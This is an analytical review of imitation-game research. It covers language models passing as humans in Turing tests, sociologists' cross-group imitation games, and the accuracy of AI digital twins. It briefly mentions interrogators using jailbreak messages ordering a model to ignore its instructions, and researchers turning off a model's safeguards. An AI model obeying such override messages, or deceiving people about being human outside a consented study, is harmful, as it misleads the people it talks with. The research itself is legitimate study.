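ELIZA served as the check on random clicking, which would have given it about half its games. It won only 23 per cent. Guessers choose the machine half the time, so even if all of ELIZA's wins came from guessing, people guessed in at most 46 per cent of its games. If the same proportion guessed when they met LLaMa with the persona, guessing would account for 23 points of its overall 56 per cent. The other 33 points would come from the 54 per cent of games that people played attentively, and LLaMa would have won 61 per cent of those. Random guessing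 therefore can't explain its success.

People probably guessed less often than that, because many who judged ELIZA to be human gave a reason. Some thought an AI system would not be so rude or sarcastic. They were paying attention, but ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did not match their idea of AI.

Random clicking cannot explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent, because it pulls a rate towards 50 per cent. GPT-4.5's rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, while LLaMa's was above 50 per cent only in the Prolific group. Interrogators who choose the machine more often than the person have noticed some difference between the two and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

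If the test requires a machine to be indistinguishable from humans, a machine that people can pick out by its greater charm has failed. Jones and Bergen answer that two real people would not score 50 per cent each either, because one of them would come closer to what interrogators expect of a human. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang. GPT-4.5 scored its 73 per cent while following such instructions, against people who had not been coached.

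Jones and Bergen ran a third study, with 205 people from Prolific, to answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. All 396 games lasted the full fifteen minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it and won 59 per cent of its games, a result of borderline statistical significance. LLaMa won 56 per cent, down from 65 per cent in the five-minute games with Prolific participants, a drop that could be due to chance. The extra ten minutes may have helped interrogators a little, but they still could not tell the human from either model.

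### What gave the machines away

Interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing imagined. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or personal life, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

The most successful interrogators typed nonsense words, hit keys at random, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Few people tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the methods worked or whether better interrogators happened to choose them. Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of being in love, for example, though many interrogators presumably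 thought that only a person could describe it.

When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typing mistake, or how smoothly the conversation ran. Their verdicts were most accurate when they noticed how a witness handled questions, such as by always asking one back, or that a witness didn't know something any AI system would know. Witnesses who showed such ignorance were usually people.

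This makes the test a poor measure of knowledge. Turing's imagined machine got a sum wrong to hide its skill at arithmetic, and a language model has to hide far more than that. The two lowest scores also suggest that the win rate doesn't measure intelligence. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, yet it won almost the same share of games as ELIZA, which consists of a few hundred lines of rules and can do neither. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

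The interrogators' age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict who would do well. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day learns its usual manner, but the persona prompt replaces that manner with another.

### An untimed game that the machine lost

A language model did far worse at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Temtsin and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, wanted to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They set no time limit and ran the game with a man and a woman as well, which Turing had made the standard for scoring the machine. They kept 37 games of each kind for analysis. Nobody played more than once, and they excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from the machine game because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts.

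The machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, fooled interrogators in one of 37 games. In the version with a man and a woman, the men fooled them in 21 of 37. By Turing's standard, the machine needed to fool interrogators about as often as the men did.

The men's score is useful because most researchers who run Turing tests leave out the game between a man and a woman. The men scored 21 in 37, or 57 per cent, which does not differ significantly from 50 per cent. In this group, at least, Turing's standard was about as demanding as the chance level that Jones and Bergen used.

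Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to say language models have passed the Turing test, and they suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their data give little support to this explanation. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogator was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, close to the 15 minutes of Jones and Bergen's third study, where two models still passed.

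The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the most similar model to it in Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4o, won only 21 per cent of its games without a persona. The prompts also differed. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, choose its own name and personality, and answer in no more than two sentences, using formal language with frequent grammatical errors. A student who writes that way is odd, and much less like most people's idea of a stranger online than the shy, slang-using persona in Jones and Bergen's study.

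The setting may account for some of the remaining difference. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, ELIZA won 18 per cent of the time against students and 27 per cent against Prolific workers, while a far more capable program won 3 per cent in New Zealand. The New Zealand interrogators may have tried harder, since they came to a laboratory, rehearsed with a dummy chatbot, and played a single game with no time limit. Model, prompt, time and setting all differed between the studies. Testing a model with Jones and Bergen's persona in the New Zealand laboratory would separate their effects.

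Temtsin and colleagues think their result may also apply to other language models. One model with one prompt is weak evidence for that, because GPT-4.5's results changed so much with its prompt. They also describe a smaller three-party trial by another researcher, in which the interrogator recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games, each lasting seven minutes. In both trials, older models without a persona like Jones and Bergen's lost the three-party game, which agrees with the lower rows of the table.

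### A game with 1.5 million players

The largest trial, an online game called *Human or Not?* that Jannai and colleagues ran, used one witness instead of two. About 1.5 million people played it, and Temtsin and colleagues put the number of conversations at more than 10 million. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another person or a language model playing a character, then guessed which it was. Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games but in only 60 per cent of games against a bot, according to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026).

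Players took the bots for people 40 per cent of the time. They were right more often overall than against bots, so they must have recognised real people in more than 68 per cent of cases. On average, they could tell bots from people to some extent, even in two minutes.

Such a large sample leaves almost no sampling error, but the design still has flaws. Both players were guessing, so some people pretended to be bots to trick their partners, which made them harder to recognize as human. Turing's rules prevent this, because the human witness is there to help the interrogator. The score also combines results from several models, and nobody could check how seriously the players took the game.

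Wellyanto and colleagues cite an early two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, compared with 66 per cent for real people.

### Captions, colours and eye movements

Machines might also imitate people in tasks other than conversation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of trials described here so far, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

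*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* describes three language tasks and three vision tasks given to people and machines. In the language tasks, they wrote captions for pictures, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, or held a conversation. In two of the vision tasks, they named the main colour of a picture or three things in it. In the third, an eye tracker recorded where people looked in a picture and in what order, and the AI systems predicted a sequence of their own. A judge then saw one answer or one conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Half of the answers came from each.

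| Task | Human answers judged human (%) | Machine answers judged machine (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67 | 46 | 57 |
| Word association | 58 | 47 | 53 |
| Conversation | 66 | 47 | 57 |
| Main colour | 55 | 61 | 58 |
| Naming objects | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Eye movements | 63 | 50 | 57 |

Zhang and colleagues use the average of the two columns, where 50 means judges could not tell machines from people. The average corrects for judges who lean towards one answer, because a judge who called everything human would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second, which averages to 50. On all six tasks, judges did only slightly better than chance.

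A low average can also mean that judges don't know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the eye-movement task by showing the same eye movements over the wrong pictures, and the judges' accuracy fell to 50 per cent. When the eye appeared to stare at one random spot throughout, judges noticed the fake 82 per cent of the time. People can therefore spot a ridiculous imitation of eye movements without being able to judge a reasonable one. Using ELIZA as a check in conversation tests raises the same worry, because an interrogator who catches a very crude chatbot may still miss a subtler one. The worry is less serious there, since people have far more practice at judging conversation than eye movements.

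For conversations, the judges read finished transcripts and could not ask questions, so Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and a machine together for up to twenty exchanges. When the machine was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, judges identified it every time. It handled questions about family and feelings badly, discussed chemistry too easily, and sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program. Its answers also differed from the humans' in length and timing because the people were typing on phones.

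Some of these faults came from safety training rather than an inability to imitate. Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with LLaMA-3-70B, a Meta model, after turning off its safeguards. In 188 trials with 28 people, judges made mistakes but became more accurate as the conversations grew longer. Jones and Bergen found no such improvement in their fifteen-minute games, which used stronger models with a better persona.

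Zhang and colleagues also used the app to test Turing's remark that a man would do badly at passing for a machine. When they asked the human witnesses to pretend to be machines, judges still identified both witnesses correctly every time.

Being better at a task also did not always make a system better at imitating people. The AI system GIT writes better picture captions than another system, BLIP, according to standard scores, but BLIP was better at fooling judges. This supports critics who want to stop measuring AI by its likeness to people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes a recent article in *Science* which argues that the focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debate about advanced AI, even though researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago.

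### Machines as judges

Machines may be able to recognise other machines even if people cannot. Zhang and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. They then used a support vector machine, a simple and long-established kind of program that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of labelled examples. The program does not need to understand the task, and it classified captions without access to the pictures.

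The program acting as judge correctly identified 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions, an average of about 78 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for human judges. In the conversation task it still averaged 66 per cent, although it saw one sentence at a time while people read the whole exchange. When an early chatbot called Blenderbot talked to another AI system, people judged it human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did for conversations between two people. Yet the program detected Blenderbot more easily than any other conversational model, because text that seems human to people can still contain clear statistical signs that a machine wrote it.

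Training explains much of the program's advantage over the human judges. When it was given only as many labelled examples as people had received in a practice round, it did worse than they did on captions, matched them on conversation, and still did better on word association. It also did worse on AI systems absent from its training examples, and its results on conversation then fell slightly below those of the human judges. Such a detector works best against systems its makers already know about, which is a weakness when new models appear every few months.

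General-purpose chatbots are less reliable judges. ChatGPT did poorly when Zhang and colleagues asked it to identify the speakers in a conversation. After seeing one labelled example, it recognised 59 per cent of the humans and 56 per cent of the machines.

In a study from October 2026, researchers asked seven chatbots to tell humans from AI. Across 98 tests, the chatbots identified only three AI participants, according to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026). They may have been unable to tell the two apart, or they may have called nearly everyone human unless the evidence was overwhelming. The number of real people they wrongly labeled as AI would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a website that relied on an ordinary chatbot to keep out machines would let most of them through.

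### Better judges and newer machines

Most of these verdicts came from ordinary people with no training and nothing at stake. Jones and Bergen suggest trying experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, practice with feedback, and games of an hour or more. Zhang and colleagues have early evidence on two of these. They recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. Telling judges after each practice trial whether they had been right produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance. In both cases, the judges saw only fixed answers. Experts who can choose the questions can gather more evidence, and the success of nonsense messages and jailbreaks suggests that judges could be taught useful techniques.

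New models come out faster than researchers can study them. GPT-5 is the newest model named in any of these experiments, GPT-4.5 had gone out of use before Jones and Bergen could test it again, and GPT-4-Turbo was several generations old by the time of Temtsin and colleagues' 2026 paper. A newer model would not necessarily score higher, because the win rate depends heavily on the prompt and on what interrogators expect. Those expectations also change. Once people learn that machines can write slang and make typing mistakes, they may become suspicious of anyone who writes like an introverted nineteen-year-old.

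### Imitating one particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task in November 2026. In their Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator knows the person the impostor is copying, as does any human impostor. To succeed, a machine has to seem like a particular friend, not just like a human.

They first ran the experiment with people only. Ten groups of three friends each played three rounds, taking turns as the interrogator, the target and the impersonator. All three chatted in one room about an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned questions about private memories, because asking what someone gave you for your birthday would end the game at once. The interrogator and the target each earned $5 if the interrogator guessed correctly, and the impersonator earned $10 if the guess was wrong.

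Interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent), which does not differ significantly from guessing, even though they had ten minutes, knew both players and could win money. Those who guessed wrong still put their chance of being right at 72 per cent on average. Close friendship seemed to help both sides, since interrogators in the closest group never chose correctly and those in the two next closest groups always did, but ten groups are too few to establish a pattern.

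Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to impersonate their lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from eleven years of chats on six platforms, his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word account of his life. Each time someone wrote in the chat, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current conversation. It then gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the other material, and prompted it to reply as he would. The system waited before answering and displayed its text at typing speed.

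Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part. When the machine played against the real author, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 20 rounds. In another version, the machine played instead against a friend pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds.

The second result is too weak to prove that a machine can imitate a man better than his friends can, since a fair coin tossed ten times gives seven or more heads about one time in six. With so few rounds, the machine's true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent against friends, and from about 18 to 57 per cent against the author himself. Wellyanto and colleagues treat both figures as suggestive and base their argument on the method. They also tested only one person, who had designed the system and kept an unusually large archive.

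The experiment also had no simple chatbot like ELIZA as a baseline. One that knew only the author's name would have shown how much the eleven years of messages contributed. Friends who were paid to identify each other did little better than chance, so a machine that does well in the same game may do so largely because the game is hard. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely he was to have written them. Current methods failed to convince these acquaintances but did far better with strangers, which suggests that a copy can sound like a plausible person without sounding like the person it imitates.

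The copy also drew on messages from people who had no say in it. The archive held the author's conversations with 2,949 others, and he had sent only 39 per cent of the messages. He removed names and sensitive conversations before using the archive, and the team destroyed the processed messages afterwards. A company selling such copies might have less reason to take these precautions.

The game tests only part of what matters to someone preparing to bargain. Because the rules ban personal questions and fix the topic, interrogators have to judge mainly by vocabulary, punctuation and temperament. A program could reproduce all of these and still be wrong about the lowest salary the author would accept. Researchers who build digital twins more often compare how the model and the person answer surveys and play economic games, which is closer to what a bargainer needs to know.

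## Experiments in which social groups imitate one another

Sociologists have adapted Turing's first version of the imitation game, in which a man tried to pass as a woman, to study how well groups of people know one another. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and their colleagues at Cardiff University ask members of one group to pretend to belong to another, while a real member of that other group questions them and judges their answers. The impostors have usually heard the other group talk but have never lived as its members do, and a language model is in much the same position towards people in general.

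### Fluency without practice

Collins ran imitation games in the late 1980s to try to show that women would be better than men at recognising men who pretended to be women. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes the attempt as fruitless. He found a better use for the game after years of fieldwork among physicists who were building detectors for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from distant events. By the late 1990s he could discuss their work with them in technical detail, although he had never built any apparatus or done any of the calculations. He called this ability interactional expertise, which is fluency in a group's language gained by talking with its members rather than by doing what they do.

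An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project, shows how demanding this fluency is. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced stray noise almost as far as the 4-kilometre detectors would need, and that their extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", an arrangement of the light that the large detectors would use. Barish said it had not, and agreed that the new arrangement could add noise, though he thought this would be a tedious problem and not a fundamental one. Someone who had only read a clear popular account of the physics would probably not have known to ask about power recycling.

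Collins then took a test, which he describes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016). A physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about his career, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of personal style, all of which helped him. He had also spent nearly a decade immersed in the field.

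Collins argues that much skilled work depends on this kind of fluency. Managers of large projects choose between technologies they could not build themselves, and reviewers assess kinds of experiments they have never done. He watched committees in gravitational-wave physics settle technical questions by talking. If he is right, a machine that had learned only how specialists talk could do some of this work.

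With Evans, he also proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person who has only talked with experts could, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. On this view, someone blind and in a wheelchair from birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking with tennis players for long enough. Collins and Evans did not really believe this when they began testing blind people in 2007, and they were surprised not to find the point where it failed. They now think the hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. They also think that talk about an activity depends on people doing it. If nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn, and a person who lost touch with players would gradually become less fluent.

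### Colour-blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while people with ordinary colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss what they see. If the ability to imitate a group depends on hearing its members talk, colour-blind people should be better at passing as people with ordinary colour vision than the other way round. Collins, Evans and two colleagues tested this prediction in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, and ran a similar test with people who have perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it.

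The researchers score these games with the identification ratio, which is the number of correct judgements minus incorrect ones, divided by all judgements, including undecided ones. If seven judges out of ten are right, two are wrong and one is undecided, the ratio is 0.5. Guessing would give a ratio of about zero, so a low ratio means the impostors did well. *Imitaatiopeli vuorovaikutuksellisen asiantuntemuksen ja yhteiskunnallisten jakojen tutkimusvälineenä* (Arminen and Simonen, 2015) collects the Cardiff group's results.

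| Group | Outsiders pretending to be members | Members pretending to be outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| People with perfect pitch | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Blind people | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Gay people | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Active Christians | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Women | 0.16 | 0.10 |

If no judge was undecided, a ratio of 0.33 means that colour-blind judges recognised the impostor two times in three. When colour-blind people pretended to have ordinary colour vision, judges did hardly better than guessing. The gap was much wider for perfect pitch and blindness. Men and women imitated each other about equally well. The figures Collins gives for blindness, "86 %:13 %", match the identification ratios in the table, although they look like each side's success rate.

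These early experiments were small. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) also points out that some people played more than one role, and that the researchers analysed their judgements as if they were independent. This makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The large gaps would probably remain under a stricter analysis, but the colour-blindness result was only just significant in the original one.

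Arsal and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while posing as the other group. Then 221 judges each read 32 descriptions, one at a time, and said whether each was genuine. Blind judges recognised sighted impostors, as expected, but sighted judges also recognised blind ones. The scores are equivalent to a judge with no bias towards either answer being right about 68 per cent of the time in the first case and 63 per cent in the second, though this difference is too small to be sure it is real.

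The blind participants had heard sighted people talk all their lives, but they still could not describe crossing a street as a sighted person would. This task was a hard test of the theory because sighted people rely on their eyes to cross a street and rarely discuss how they do it. The judges also could not choose the question, as they could in the Cardiff games, where a sighted judge might have asked about films or holidays. Those questions would have been easier for a blind impostor to answer convincingly.

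### Do minorities have an advantage?

In the table, members of the smaller group were also better at posing as outsiders in the games on religion and sexuality, and the Cardiff group concluded that minorities generally imitate majorities better than majorities imitate them. A religious game in Helsinki suggests another explanation. A Christian judge asked the players what grace meant to them and whether anyone could misuse it. One player spelled out *armo*, the Finnish word for grace, as an acronym for undeserved love, and said that people misuse grace if they accept it without wishing to mend their lives. The other replied that grace comes from God alone, so nobody can misuse it. The judge found this answer too vague and was sure that the first player was the Christian. Across the Helsinki games, Christians recognised impostors with a ratio of 0.65, close to the 0.68 in Cardiff.

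A non-religious judge has no obvious question of this kind to ask, because non-religious students share no doctrine and may have little in common except not going to church. Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, therefore call the minority's greater skill illusory. In their view, the important distinction is between groups that actively maintain themselves, as a congregation does, and categories that people happen to fall into. People with ordinary colour vision could also be described as such a category, since they hardly think of themselves as a group.

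Two other critics, Ribeiro and Lima, made a related point about the judges. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly expect them to read traffic lights by the position of the lamps. A colour-blind judge can therefore ask about traffic lights to catch an impostor, while a judge with ordinary vision lacks this inside knowledge. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that judges affect the result, but reply that an impostor still has to give plausible answers and can have learned them only by talking with the other group. Both sides may be right. A ratio of zero shows that the impostors were good enough for those judges, but easy questions lower the standard they had to meet.

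### Power or exposure

Members of a weaker group may have to understand a stronger one to get by, while the stronger group can ignore the weaker one. On this view, minorities would be good impostors because they have less power, and not just because they hear the majority more often. The cases of colour-blindness and perfect pitch suggest that power is not the complete explanation, since nobody dominates people with perfect pitch.

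Games between ethnic groups offer a better comparison. *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018) describes two games in Helsinki with 20 native Finns and 20 Finnish Somalis. Finnish Somalis are at the bottom of Finland's ethnic hierarchy and largely excluded from the majority's social life. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen 2026) reports that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found majority Finns hard to imitate, which counts against the idea that a weak social position makes people good impostors.

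Finland's Swedish speakers are also a minority, but a powerful one, and most of them speak Finnish. *Searching for lasting biculturalism*, a 2023 study using imitation games, found them indistinguishable from the Finnish-speaking majority in cultural competence, except within one of their own institutions. In South Africa, Collins found that white people understood black people much better than black people understood white people. He suggests that changing power relations may be responsible. The result also fits the idea that the smaller group hears more of the larger one, since white South Africans are less than a tenth of the population. However, a history of segregation makes it hard to infer contact from population size.

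Exposure to another group explains these cases better than lack of power does. Power may still matter indirectly, because it affects who has to listen to whom, and an excluded group hears less of what the others say.

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested the effect of power in the laboratory. They asked some people to recall having power over someone and others to recall being in someone's power, then asked them all to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power more often drew it so that it read correctly from their own point of view and backwards to anyone facing them. The experiment became a standard example of how power makes people worse at seeing things as others do. Ten years later, a project called Many Labs 3 repeated it at about twenty universities and found almost no effect. This removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence that power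 has this influence, but it does not show that real power has none, because recalling an incident for a few minutes is a weak substitute for years in charge.

### Passing as a political opponent

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of the game for politics, the ideological Turing test. In Scientific American's *Visions*, Charles Choi describes it as a test of whether partisans can explain their opponents' beliefs well enough that an outsider could not tell them from people who hold those beliefs. Caplan was answering another economist, Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. The blogger Leah Libresco, then an atheist, later organised a version for Christians and atheists.

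The test makes it possible to check a claim like Krugman's, but its difficulty depends on who judges. In the street-crossing experiment, blind judges were clearly better than sighted ones at recognising sighted people who posed as blind. Similarly, a socialist's imitation of a conservative might convince a neutral reader but not conservatives. Volunteers who enjoy arguing with the other side are also likely to be better at imitating it than most voters. Even a good score shows only that someone can state a view, which a person can do after reading the other side's best writers, without knowing how its ordinary supporters would vote on a particular proposal.

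### ChatGPT in Finnish

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen used the sociologists' game to test a language model. They registered in advance a prediction that the model would fail, although language models had already passed in English with American judges. They expected it to fail because Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Finns also use AI a great deal, so they might recognise its style.

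The 36 people who finished the experiment each acted as a judge and as a human witness. A judge typed a question and saw an answer from another participant beside one from ChatGPT 5.2. The judge then guessed which was from the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge made a final choice. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

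The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for its persona. The result was a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details and does not try to seem clever or helpful. Jones and Bergen had used a persona written by people, so their work did not show whether a model could work out for itself how a convincing person behaves. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could, at least when asked to plan first. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer. This removed a clue unrelated to Finnish culture, but it also gave the model some help.

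Seventeen of the 36 final judgements were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio is therefore (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. This does not differ significantly from zero, so the model passed by the researchers' criterion.

With only 36 judges, the true ratio could be quite far from zero. If each judge scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for undecided, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.97. The standard error is this divided by the square root of 36, or 0.16, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right 64 per cent of the time and wrong 28 per cent, which is slightly better than colour-blind judges did at recognising impostors in Cardiff. With three judges undecided, the model would have failed only if at least 23 of the other 33 had been right.

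The judgements after each question give firmer support. Of these 178 judgements, 66 were correct, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Averaged by participant, the ratio was −0.03, with a range of about −0.21 to 0.15. Judges who saw one pair of answers at a time therefore probably had at most a slight ability to identify the human.

### Why colloquial Finnish misled the judges

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 judgements by the kind of evidence the judge relied on.

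| Evidence used | Judgements | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Wording, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The two researchers often disagreed at first about how to classify a judgement, so the smaller differences mean little. But judges who relied on language did much worse than chance. Without the 58 judgements based on language, the ratio would have been about 0.13.

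Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. In 23 judgements, they gave it as a reason for thinking that a witness was human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one typical case, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, leaving out a comma and using a spoken verb form. The other advised taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge judged the first to be human because of the comma and the verb, and ignored the more specific advice in the second answer.

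The judges assumed that a model would write textbook Finnish, but this one had instructions to write casually. The real people had no reason to sound more human than usual, and some of them evidently wrote fairly correct Finnish. In games between people, language has consistently been the most reliable clue, because an outsider tends to get the local way of talking slightly wrong. Judging by language failed here because the model had learned the local way of talking better than the judges thought possible.

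Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier test among rock climbers, a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen's interrogators got little help from questions about human experience. Climbers who ask about fear on a rock face, however, have felt it and know how other climbers talk about it, so they can notice an unconvincing answer that a stranger would miss.

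### What a language model has heard

Collins wrote in 2016 that fluent speech was still "a distant dream" for computers. Four years later, in *Interactional Imogen*, he argued that if engineers could build a machine that mimicked the human brain, immersion in talk alone might let it pass any Turing test. He left open whether it would also need some kind of body with senses. Developers have since produced fluent machines by training them on text, without copying the brain in any detail. Their success supports his view that much of a way of life is present in how people talk about it.

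A language model resembles an outsider who has heard nearly everyone talk. Collins needed years to become fluent in one branch of physics, while a model learns from the writing of physicists, Christians, climbers and Finnish students together, including groups that seldom speak to each other. It has less to learn from on subjects people seldom write about, and the street-crossing and climbing tests both suggest that bodily experience is one of them. A model can also fall behind when a group's way of talking changes after the model is trained, as a person can after losing touch with the group.

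People have no comparable access to models. Most of those who signed up for the Finnish experiment used language models at least monthly, yet the judges did no better than chance. The asymmetry extends to information about what the other side expects. ChatGPT 5.2 could draw on what people have written about AI, like the colour-blind judge who knows what others believe about traffic lights. The prompt it wrote for itself included warnings against lists, textbook structure, overly balanced arguments and constant friendly approval, which are habits people use to try to recognise a machine.

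## Experiments on predicting, persuading and bargaining with people

In the pricing example, a seller with a perfect copy of the buyer took the whole gain from trade. No one has a perfect copy of a person, and the closest thing is a digital twin, usually a language model that receives one person's interview or survey answers and replies to new questions as that person might. Researchers have measured how accurate these twins are and, separately, how well AI systems persuade people and bargain on their behalf.

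### How well a twin knows its person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. The latest version uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and opinions. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for money. The researchers gave the model some of this material, held back the answers they wanted it to predict, and counted how often its survey answers matched the person's.

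| Basis of the prediction | Same answer as the person (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
| Demographic details | 60.4 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Predicting people's answers from age, race, party and similar details is hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview raises accuracy by nine percentage points. The model could sometimes find the answer in the transcript and sometimes infer it, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. People themselves changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so the best twins closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a demographic guess and the person's own consistency. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80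 per cent of each two-hour interview's transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent.

The twins were much less useful for predicting what people do in games about money, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across the games was 0.27 with demographic details alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey added. Assuming that everyone makes the average choice gives an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The model tended to predict whichever choice would earn the most. A bargainer who rehearsed with such a twin might conclude that the real person would accept a low offer, when many people would refuse it out of pride.

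Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They based each twin on a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The average correlation between twins and their own people was only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly and 0 that they captured none. Demographic details alone gave about 0.15. Changing the model helped little, and the best version reached 0.23.

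### How both results can be true

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team reported correlations across questions for each person, while their own were calculated across people for each question. Suppose a survey asks people to rate parking fines, their job and their best friend from 1 to 7. A model that answers 1, 4 and 7 for everybody will correlate strongly with almost any individual across the three questions, because almost everyone prefers friends to fines. But it cannot identify who likes their job more than other people do. A company that wants to know which customers will buy needs the comparison across people.

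Park and colleagues' personality results show that a high correlation can make predictions look more accurate than they are. Predictions from demographic details correlated 0.73 with people's scores, yet their average error was no smaller than if the model had predicted the sample average for everyone.

The choice of questions also matters. On the General Social Survey, the best twins in Park's study matched their own person's answers 73 per cent of the time and those of a generic simulation, which knew nothing about the person, 64 per cent of the time. In Peng's study, the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to the person's. Park's survey questions covered politics, religion, work and family, which people discuss at length when interviewed about their lives. In many of Peng's studies, people faced situations that nobody had asked them about before. The interview also did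 nothing to improve Park's twins in economic games. A twin seems to do best on questions close to what its person has already talked about, which is a serious limitation for a negotiator whose opponent has never discussed the deal.

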